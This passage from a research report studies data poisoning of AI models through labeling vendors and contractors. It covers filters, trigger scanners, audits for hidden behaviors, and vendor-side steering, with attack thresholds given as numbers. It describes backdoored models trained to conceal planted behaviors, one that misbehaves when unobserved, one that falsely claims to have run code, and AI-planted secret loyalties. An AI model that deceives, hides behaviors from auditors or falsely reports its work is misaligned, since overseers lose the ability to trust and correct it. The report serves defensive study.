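Detection depended as much on the target of the attack as on the filter. Clustering caught 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys but only 6% of comparable prompts about the UK. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the ordinary data and the UK in 2.2%, so a batch of prompts about turkeys probably stands out more. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the fine-tuning attacks. In the reinforcement learning attacks for the UK, removing data at random reduced the model's bias about as much as the filters did, so Draganov and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the reduction.

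The filters also raised many false alarms on safety data. The researchers ran them on a clean set of harmful requests of the kind companies use to teach refusals. At a setting meant to flag 10% of clean items, clustering flagged 13.6% and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. The researchers had tuned both filters on ordinary instructions, which use different words from harmful requests. To screen refusal examples this way, a company would need a trusted set of them for comparison.

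Unlike these attacks, a contractor's would poison far less than 25% of the data and might use a trigger. A fixed trigger word could be easier to find with a word count than a fondness for the UK, because it would recur in the suspect data and hardly ever appear in the trusted data. The researchers didn't test this, but they list backdoors among the attacks to try next.

Even an imperfect filter can be useful if a person reads what it flags. A filter that did as well on written answers as clustering did on the turkey prompts would catch 68% of the poisoned examples and flag 1% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 with 34 poisoned examples, it would flag about 23 of them and 1,000 clean ones. Reviewing the flagged items would take an eighth of the reading that random sampling requires and turn up many more poisoned examples. Deleting them without reading them is less dependable. It would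 leave 11 poisoned examples, and by Souly and colleagues' formula the attack success rate would fall from 80% to about 10%. But if the contractor had written 90 poisoned examples, 29 would remain and the attack would still succeed about 74% of the time.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of filter on training data for AI agents, which are models that browse websites or operate software. A simulated attacker supplied example tasks in which a trigger led the agent to send private data to an outside server. Four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognize unsafe content, screened the examples before training.

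| Guardrail model | Web tasks, poisoned flagged | Web tasks, clean flagged | Tool tasks, poisoned flagged | Tool tasks, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-Guard 8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

None of them helped much. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean tool tasks because such tasks often include addresses and credit card numbers. In a second version of the attack, the poison entered through compromised websites or tools. AprielGuard did much better on the web tasks in this version and caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. About 370 would still have been left, more than the 225 at which a backdoor began to appear in the researchers' other web experiments.

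Guardrail models look for text that is harmful in itself, but sending data to a server is a normal step in many tasks and is malicious only in some contexts. More capable judges did not reliably solve this problem. When Boisvert and colleagues had GPT-5 mini monitor the trained agent's actions, it caught every malicious action in the web tasks with no false alarms. In the tool tasks, it caught no malicious actions and flagged 89% of the harmless ones.

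A company could use a more specialized screen for preference pairs, the SAFER scores that Shi and colleagues compute from a reward model's internal features. Each pair's score measures how much safer the chosen answer looks than the rejected one. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the features' relevance to safety, and its ratings exactly matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time on a sample of 500 features.

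Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a small reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and a larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% instead gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more than the lowest 4% didn't raise the scores further, probably because it also discarded rare but informative pairs. Nobody had poisoned this dataset, so these small improvements came from removing ordinary labeling errors.

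The method could work better against deliberate flips. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of a pair's score, so flipping the label on a pair with a very high score moves it to the bottom of the ranking. The most damaging flips should therefore be among the easiest to find. This holds only if the poison hasn't distorted the scores, so a company would do better to compute them with an older reward model that it trusts. Shi and colleagues didn't try to recover planted flips, so this remains a prediction.

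### Searching the trained model for a trigger

If poison gets past every check on the data, a company can still look for it in the model, for example by searching for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that asked teams to do this for five LLaMA-2 7B models. The organizers had used Rando and Tramèr's method to give each model a different trigger, at a poisoning rate of 25%. Teams received the models, the clean preference data and an unpoisoned reward model, and had to find a short string that made each model's answers as harmful as possible.

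Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The models' average safety scores totaled 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team reached −33.4 and the second −29.7. The second team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character. Five teams finished within 12 points of the total without a trigger.

The two best teams compared the five models. Each model stores a vector for every word fragment it can read, and training on a trigger had moved the vectors of that trigger's fragments in one model but not in the other four. Rando and colleagues note that a real defender is unlikely to have such closely related models with different poison. A company that trains its own models and records who wrote the data could produce some by training small copies, each without the data from a different group of contractors. That would be expensive, and nobody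 seems to have tested it for this purpose. The organizers also left open whether the search works at lower poisoning rates. Their models had a rate of 25%, five times the 5% that a working backdoor needs.

The contest also showed that finding a harmful string doesn't prove that someone planted it. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no fragment with it. Many clean models have strings that defeat their safety training, so a company would need other evidence before it accused a contractor.

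Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that a team at Microsoft developed. It needs the model's weights but no training data, related models or knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the fact that backdoored models often memorize their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and has it continue the text 510 times under different settings. The continuations often contain pieces of training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur and gives each candidate $x$ a score:

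$$L(x)=\text{average over test prompts of }\;\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}$$

The score is low when the string behaves like a trigger. $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ measures how much the model uses the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, and the model uses a trigger less than it uses ordinary text. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ measures how varied the model's output is, and a trigger usually makes it more predictable. $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

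The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that makes them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would get the same result 5% of the time. It missed backdoors when the trigger was not on its list of candidates or did not rank in the top ten. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier scanners.

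This scanner would have more trouble finding the backdoor that a dishonest contractor would most likely plant, which is a trigger that unlocks harmful answers. Microsoft states that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defenses. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers produces a different output for each request. It would also barely change the answers to harmless questions, so the 24 simple questions in the scanner's test for fixed outputs might not reveal it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tailored the final check to each of their two backdoors, and a company would have to design its own check, with harmful requests among the test prompts, to catch this one. They planted all their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the scanner would find one planted through preference labels.

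The scanner also depends on memorization, which varies between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) applied the scanner to one of its own backdoored models and found only weak signs that the model had memorized the poison.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as a date or a subject, are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another approach, which trains a poisoned model to work out its own trigger and state it.

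### Looking for the hidden behavior instead

A general tilt has no trigger, so a search for triggers cannot find it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about poisoned code models, which may write insecure code without any trigger. Audits for hidden behavior start by examining what the model does, and can in principle find both tilts and backdoors.

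*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests audits for planted behaviors on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised the figure to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less.

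The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and in only 22% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. A contractor's written answers are much more like the sample conversations than the documents, but a contractor would have less opportunity to train the model to conceal what it had learned.

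Testing did reveal some behaviors that depend on context. One set of models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, but one tool exposed it in 14 of 16 runs on one model and 15 of 16 on another. The tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a clean model.

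In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test that requires the auditor to suspect a particular behavior but not to know its trigger. The auditor trains the model on open examples of that behavior while allowing only a small fraction $p$ of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. The test measures

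$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

where $e$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after $t$ training steps, $M_{t,p}$ is the model trained with the limit and $M_{t,1}$ is the same model trained without it.

The researchers first applied the test to five small models that misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers. The test distinguished these models from clean ones, but ten standard prompting tricks could not. The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model, sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. With 5% of the weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for this behavior and zero for two behaviors that the model isn't known to have.

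A company worried about poisoned refusal examples knows to test for compliance with harmful requests. It would also need a clean model for comparison and a suitable value of $p$, the fraction of weights allowed to change, because a value that is too high or too low hides the difference. Kane and colleagues have not compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit or tried it on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

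Haselhorst and colleagues assume less about what the auditor suspects. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of those prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behavior. They then score each new prompt $x$ by how far the two models differ:

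$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\mathrm{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\mathrm{suspect}}(x)\right\|$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activity in layer $l$. The highest-scoring prompts should be closest in meaning to the trigger, so they give the auditor an idea of what to investigate.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and rated the top ten from 0 to 1 by how relevant they were to the backdoor. The top ten scored 0.69 and 0.80 for two models from the 2024 contest, and 0.34 for a model with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. A random order would score about 0.02. However, the researchers had chosen a few of the 518 groups because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some like them. An auditor whose collection lacked such prompts would see much less evidence of the backdoor. In the researchers' tests, a simulated attacker who knew about the method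 could not defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

No one has yet tested either method on a model as large as those that leading companies sell. Tests of this kind also fail easily when their baseline for normal behavior is wrong. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual directions of change in a model's weights. It flagged every task with malicious behavior, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tool tasks and all of the harmless web tasks because they had calibrated it on different data.

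### A research agenda for detection

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) proposes developing attacks and defenses against each other. One team tries to poison a model without being detected, the other tries to find the poison, and each responds to the other's latest success. The note addresses a more serious threat than most of the attacks described here. An employee, a foreign government or a misaligned AI could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might then pass on to its successors. According to the note, such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

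The agenda distinguishes three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company audits its trained models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. Plan B lacks the records, and Plan C has only the audits. The author suspected that leading companies were at Plan C. The note suggests putting about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan B gets the most because a company might well reach dangerous capabilities within a few years, before it has complete records. The author considers Plan A the most effective in the long run.

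The records in Plan A would let a company filter contractors' data before training and give auditors material to examine afterward. Forethought also suggests recording where data came from and keeping some details of the filters secret from most staff. *Insider Training* had likewise called for combining data filters with audits of the model. Two of its researchers, Andrew Draganov and Mary Phuong, commented on the note.

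One of the note's open questions is whether a defender can find a password-activated loyalty by examining the model's internals without knowing the password. Haselhorst and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible for simpler backdoors in small models. Another open question is whether planting ten known triggers in a model and then training them out would also remove an unknown one. If so, a company could do this as a precaution, without first detecting the poison.

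## Whether reliance on vendors widens the attack surface

Majority votes, gold questions and audits depend on someone deciding who does which task, which answers count as right and what records to keep. A company that buys its labels often leaves some of those decisions to the vendor. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that poisoning the data used after pretraining takes insider access, because most of that data comes from private sources. When a vendor supplies the data, the insiders include people the AI company did not hire.

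### Who can change what

An AI company hires a vendor, the vendor may pass some of the work to a subcontractor, and either of them recruits the people who do it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and its partner TechEquity, describes US workers who train AI models as employed by "complex webs of contractors". Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document that puts the workforce on OpenAI projects at up to ten thousand contractors or more. Some contractors review the work of others.

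The table shows what each person could alter if the vendor runs the project day to day. Contracts differ, and a company that writes its own gold questions or assigns the tasks itself takes that power away from the vendor.

| Person | Labels and written answers | Instructions | Gold answers | Task assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employee with access to the data | All of them, after delivery | Yes | Yes, in the company's own tests | Only if the company assigns tasks |
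| Vendor's project manager | All of the vendor's, before delivery | Yes, in the version contractors see | Yes, if the vendor writes or stores them | Yes |
| Subcontractor's manager | Those of the subcontractor's recruits | Can add explanations | Usually not | Among the subcontractor's recruits |
| Contractor who reviews others | Those under review | No | No | No |
| Ordinary contractor | Their own | No | No | No |

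An intruder who takes over one of these people's accounts has the same reach as its owner.

A contractor has to flip labels one at a time, but a project manager can change many at once by giving honest contractors misleading instructions. If 100 contractors each label 100 preference pairs a day, a misleading instruction can affect up to 10,000 labels in one day. That is nearly five times the 2,127 flips that Rando and Tramèr needed for a backdoor in the chat model. However, the comparison overstates the manager's advantage, because a general instruction biases the model without creating a backdoor, and any of the 100 people who read it could notice the problem.

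Changing the gold answers, which the vendor uses to test contractors, has a slower effect. Suppose 60 of 100 contractors judge borderline requests strictly and 40 judge them leniently, and the vendor treats the lenient answer as correct. If half of the strict contractors fail the test and leave, the lenient ones outnumber the remaining strict ones 40 to 30. A majority vote then gives the lenient answer, even though everyone who stays is honest.

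### Dishonest, bribed and impersonated contractors

The closest thing to a documented case of poisoning comes from an anonymous contractor who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. This is not a confirmed case of poisoned safety data, because Cox does not say that any of the work concerned safety, and the account rests on the contractor's word.

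The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too, and the arithmetic supports this. If one contractor in 300 always picks the worse answer and the rest err 16% of the time, the share of wrong labels rises from 16% to 16.3%, and the reward model's optimal score gap between the better and worse answers shrinks by only 0.02 points. Sabotage without a trigger is among the least effective things a lone contractor can do. But the case shows that a contractor can intend sabotage and keep working, and someone with a more specific aim might also have gone unnoticed.

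To bribe a contractor, an attacker has to find one who is willing. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Intel 471 of 85 records from criminal forums and marketplaces. In 45 of them, criminals were trying to recruit insiders. Some offered a payment for each action, and others wanted people who would apply for a job at a chosen company in order to misuse the position. The most common targets were transportation companies, followed by technology and telecommunications companies. Pogorelec mentions no AI data vendors, so the records are evidence that a market for insiders exists, but not that anyone has used it to reach labeling work.

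Contractors' pay gives a rough idea of how large a bribe would need to be. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among the workers surveyed, 86% of whom worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. At that wage, a contractor would earn about $2,500 for the 21 eight-hour days of labeling needed to poison 5% of Rando and Tramèr's dataset. A bribe would have to be worth more than the job the contractor might lose, and the briber would need to find someone on the right project. Still, money is unlikely to be the obstacle for a government or a criminal group.

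The best-known cases of hiring under false identities come from fields other than data labeling. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers, who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. Those workers mainly wanted the wages. Labeling is also remote work, often with less contact between worker and employer than in an IT job, so a vendor that checks identity only at sign-up is open to the same deception.

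Shared and sold accounts make the records used in audits less reliable. The vendor's files link each label to an account, so someone other than the current user may have earned the account's good score on past gold questions. Usually only the vendor can check who is using an account, because the AI company may receive only a worker number.

### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026 intruders reached the data of Mercor, one of the largest vendors. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to provide training data, and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive data about companies and users. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect their programs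 to AI models, after somebody put malicious code into a version of it.

The breach may have exposed how leading companies train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action concerning more than 40,000 people followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. The pause was still in force in July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) puts the leak at 4 terabytes.

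All of these accounts describe stolen or exposed data, which security specialists call a loss of confidentiality. None describes altered labels, which would be a loss of integrity, so the breach is not evidence that anyone poisoned a model. It is good evidence that an outsider can get into a vendor's systems through software the AI companies did not choose, without deceiving or bribing a contractor.

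Leaked information can also make a later attack easier. Halborn (2026), a security firm, warned after the breach that knowing how OpenAI collects its training data could help attackers poison it more effectively. Banerjee makes a similar point about insiders, who can study a company's data filters and prepare items that the filters miss. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack with influential pairs partly supports the warning, but their attacker had the complete dataset, and a description of collection methods is much less useful than that.

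### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) summarizes Cox's main finding, that vendors had dismissed several contractors working on OpenAI's models for having AI do the work. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that vendors let people go for it all the time. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, whose spokesperson said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI declined to comment.

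These people were saving effort, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm a model. Their dismissals are one favorable sign about oversight, because they show that somebody was reading individual contractors' work and acting on it. Under their instructions, reviewers cannot use automated AI detectors, which are deemed unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of a person's work. This is also how an auditor would best find a dishonest contractor.

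Contractors' use of AI to write their text seems to have stayed common even though it was forbidden and was, in one contractor's words, "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly. Nobody knows how many cases the reviewers missed. A review process that catches AI-written text could also easily miss flipped labels, because AI text tends to have a recognizable style, while a flipped label looks the same as an honest one.

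Undisclosed AI use could itself be a security risk. Banerjee describes how one model can pass a preference to another built on the same base model through unrelated text, much as in Clarke and colleagues' number lists. Contractors who paste in answers from a company's own chatbot may be supplying text from a model closely related to the one in training. This is harmless if the chatbot has no harmful preferences to pass on, but the company would still believe it was buying independent human judgment.

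### Steering a model with honest labels

A vendor that assigns tasks can influence a model even when every contractor is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied a "collector" who decides which people judge which items. The collector can't change the judgments, the training method, how many items each person judges or how many people judge each item. In the tests on safety judgments, the collector also had to keep the demographic mix of each item's judges the same.

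Suppose Alice calls 60% of borderline answers about health unsafe but only 20% of those about politics, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, about 20% of their judgments will be "unsafe". If the collector swaps their subjects, the figure rises to 60%, though each still judges one subject and neither has said anything untrue. The swap works because Alice and Bob are strict about different subjects. If Alice were simply stricter than Bob about everything, it would not change the overall rate, because one subject's share of "unsafe" judgments would rise by as much as the other's fell.

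In general terms, let $y_{ip}$ be person $i$'s honest judgment of item $p$, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let $m_{ip}$ be 1 if that person judges that item and 0 otherwise. The model learns to predict the average judgment on each item,

$$q_p=\frac{1}{k_p}\sum_i m_{ip}\,y_{ip}$$

where $k_p$ is the number of people who judge the item. The collector doesn't know $y_{ip}$ in advance, so it uses each person's past judgments on similar items to make a prediction $\hat{y}_{ip}$. To push the model toward calling more answers unsafe, it then chooses the assignments that maximize

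$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}\,\hat{y}_{ip}$$

without changing anyone's workload or the number of judgments per item.

Liu and colleagues tested this on DICES, a public dataset in which many people judged the safety of the same chatbot answers. Because these judgments already existed, the researchers could simulate any assignment by selecting the judgments it would have produced. They trained a small scorer based on Qwen3.5-2B to predict whether people would call an answer unsafe. The table compares scorers trained on steered assignments with the average of six scorers trained on assignments made without looking at past judgments.

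| Design | People | Judgments used in training | Change in answers flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 answers, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.13 | 48.48 to 76.65 |
| 350 answers, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.02 | 0.05 to 12.70 |
| 990 answers, smaller training set | 144 | 432 | +8.88 | 5.02 to 13.05 |
| 990 answers, larger training set | 144 | 1,296 | +6.11 | −2.58 to 14.06 |

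The 63-point result is an outlier. The same people and procedure gave only 5 points when the researchers divided the answers differently. In the fourth design, the interval includes zero, and an earlier comparison with two ordinary assignments instead of six gave −5.54 points. Results there also varied with the ordinary assignment used, since scorers trained on different ones disagreed on 13% of the answers. A collector could therefore expect to move the scorer in the intended direction, but not by a predictable amount.

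The researchers also calculated how many labels someone would have to flip to turn an ordinary assignment's training data into the steered version, which the collector had produced without any false labels. In the first split, it was 94 or 95 of the 312 judgments (about 30%), depending on the starting assignment. Each person had supplied only three judgments, so even if each liar falsified all three, at least 32 of the 104 people would have had to lie. In the other designs, the share of judgments was between 18% and 27%.

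A contractor can't do this, because contractors neither choose their own tasks nor see how others have judged in the past. Access to those past judgments is essential. In the first split, linking 100 past judgments to each person instead of 10 raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe by 49 percentage points. In a second dataset, where people rated hazards in road videos, the steering depended on knowing which kinds of video each person had rated unusually high or low. Shuffling that information reduced the gap between scorers steered up and scorers steered down from 7.0 points on a 100-point scale to about zero.

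Liu and colleagues write about collectors in general, but it seems reasonable to extend their argument to vendors. A vendor that schedules its own workforce and keeps the results of earlier projects has what a collector needs to carry out the manipulation. Gold questions, majority votes and spot checks would miss it because they look for wrong labels. The drop in the scorer's quality might be easier to notice. On the 990-answer designs, the chance that the scorer ranked a random unsafe answer above a random safe one fell by 5 or 6 percentage points.

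A vendor could gain only so much from this method. It depends on honest people disagreeing, so it has little effect on clear cases such as an obviously dangerous request, and it produces a tilt rather than a backdoor. All four results in the table are for steering toward more caution. The researchers steered about equally well in both directions on the road videos, but nobody has tried that with preference pairs or a chat model.

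A company can take back most of this power without extra labeling. When a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half of the video assignments, the gap between scorers steered up and those steered down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items of each kind helped less on the videos and showed no clear benefit on the chatbot answers. Adjusting the finished scores against a separate set of judgments also weakened the effect. The simplest remedy is for the AI company to assign the tasks itself, at random.

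### Vendors compared with a company's own staff

One argument that vendors add risk is that they put more people in a position to corrupt the data. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly do so, a project with 10,000 contractors has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, while a team of 1,000 employees has a 10% chance. The vendor also brings managers, software and subcontractors that the AI company can't inspect.

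A larger workforce also gives each member a smaller share of the work. If 10,000 people divided a dataset of 42,500 preference pairs equally, each would label about four, which is too few for any published attack. In practice the work is seldom divided equally, as Anthropic's 2022 project showed. But if 10,000 contractors each wrote 100 answers, a single contractor would still supply more than the few dozen examples required by Souly and colleagues' formula.

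Employees are fewer than contractors but can do much more harm, because someone on the training team may be able to edit the dataset after all the checks are done, change the filters or alter the training code. An AI company that moved all its labeling in-house would also have to hire and vet thousands of people, many of them for short projects, and might do this worse than a firm that specializes in it. A large vendor can compare a worker's record across several clients and notice when one person has two accounts. AI companies rarely share such information with each other.

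It is less clear whether vendors make good use of that position. In the union's survey of 160 workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training, and over half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns on these workers' behalf, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. But if honest contractors make careless errors, a dishonest contractor's deliberate ones are harder to detect.

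硅星人Pro reports that AI companies have started to run ablations, training a model with and without a supplier's data to see what the data adds, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor. This gives vendors a commercial reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet if they discover a dishonest contractor. An ablation also measures usefulness, so it would probably miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior unchanged.

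One vendor often serves several AI companies, so a single intrusion can reach data for competing models. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子. Vendors also serve clients in rival countries. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is looking for more clients in Asia, including Chinese developers.

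Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two competing vendors, micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor, and that Mercor's head denied it was helping clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The quarrel is about leaking secrets, not poisoning, and rivals have an obvious interest in it. A vendor with so much business to lose also has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, as Meta's long suspension shows.

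### Four vendors instead of one

Spreading the work over several vendors looks like an obvious precaution, but it makes some attacks more likely. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance that an attacker gains control of its data, and that the chances are independent. With four vendors, the chance that the attacker controls at least one is

$$1-0.98^4 = 0.078$$

or 7.8%. With a single vendor it is 2%, but that vendor supplies everything. If the four share the work equally, the attacker can expect to reach 2% of the data on average in either case. Splitting the work exchanges a small chance of losing the whole dataset for a larger chance of losing a quarter of it.

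Whether one vendor or four is riskier depends on the attack. Planting a backdoor with poisoned refusal examples takes few of them. In one experiment 90 were enough, and a vendor that writes a quarter of a set of 4,500 supplies 1,125. Any one of the four vendors could plant that backdoor, so splitting the work nearly quadruples the risk. Splitting the work lowers the risk when honest labels counteract the poisoned ones. Making a model indifferent between good and bad answers takes about half of the labels, so an attacker would need two of the four vendors. The chance of that is 0.23%, about a ninth of the risk with a single vendor.

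Using several vendors is more useful when their work overlaps, because the company can compare their labels. If Rando and Tramèr's 42,500 pairs were divided equally among four vendors, the company could have the others relabel a tenth of each vendor's pairs, or about 1,060. Honest vendors would disagree on about 27% of these if their contractors agreed as often as OpenAI's did in 2022. A vendor that hid all 2,127 flips in its own share would disagree with the others on about 36%, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 3 points. The company could also see which of the four vendors was out of line, which it couldn't do with only two.

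The same overlap would miss smaller attacks. Flipping 212 pairs, which is enough to corrupt the reward model, raises the disagreement rate by about 1 point, an increase that could easily occur by chance. Dividing the roles is more promising against these attacks. If one vendor's contractors write the prompts and another's judge the answers, an attacker needs control of both to plant a preference backdoor of the kind Rando and Tramèr describe, and the chance of that is 0.04%.

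These figures assume that vendors fail independently, which is optimistic because contractors move between vendors and vendors use the same software. According to Halborn, Mercor noted that the LiteLLM attack affected thousands of companies. Suppose half of each vendor's 2% risk comes from a shared cause that hits all four together. The chance of losing at least one vendor then falls to 4.9%, but the chance of losing two or more rises from 0.23% to about 1.1%, which removes much of the protection from overlapping work.

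### Contracts, official guidance and company policies

Contracts already regulate some of what contractors do, as Mercor's ban on using AI shows. The agreements between AI companies and vendors are mostly private, and the little that companies publish covers other matters, such as Anthropic's pay and wellness standards. To limit poisoning, a contract would need to give the AI company control of gold answers and task assignments, a record of who produced each item, a say over subcontractors, and prompt notice of any breach or dismissal for dishonest work. Notice of dismissals matters because a vendor that removes a contractor without telling the AI company may leave that person's labels in the dataset.

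Government guidance covers part of the problem. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It treats the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of the main risks, and recommends tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to reveal changes. A signature can show that nobody altered a label between the vendor and the company, but a poisoned item that a contractor submits in the normal way would also carry a valid signature.

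*Adversarial Machine Learning*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025, classifies poisoning attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the labels. It gives companies a shared vocabulary and an overview of defenses. Its recommendations are voluntary, so they bind a vendor only if an AI company writes them into a contract.

Companies have had clearer guidance on preventing theft than on preventing tampering. Banerjee credits the research organization RAND with a strong framework for keeping model weights secret and writes that no equivalent exists for integrity. Forethought suspects that leading companies rely mainly on audits of the finished model. If both are right, a company could meet a demanding standard for protecting its weights and still do little to check the labels it gets from a vendor.

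Microsoft security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The post treats the data and models used after pretraining as a supply chain, much as security teams treat software from outside suppliers. On that view, a company should check a delivery of refusal examples as carefully as it would a new software library.

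Even a good contract offers little protection once the vendor no longer exists. Sama, a former vendor to Meta and OpenAI, is winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). If a backdoor is found years after a vendor closes, the AI company can trace the person responsible only if it kept its own copy of the records.
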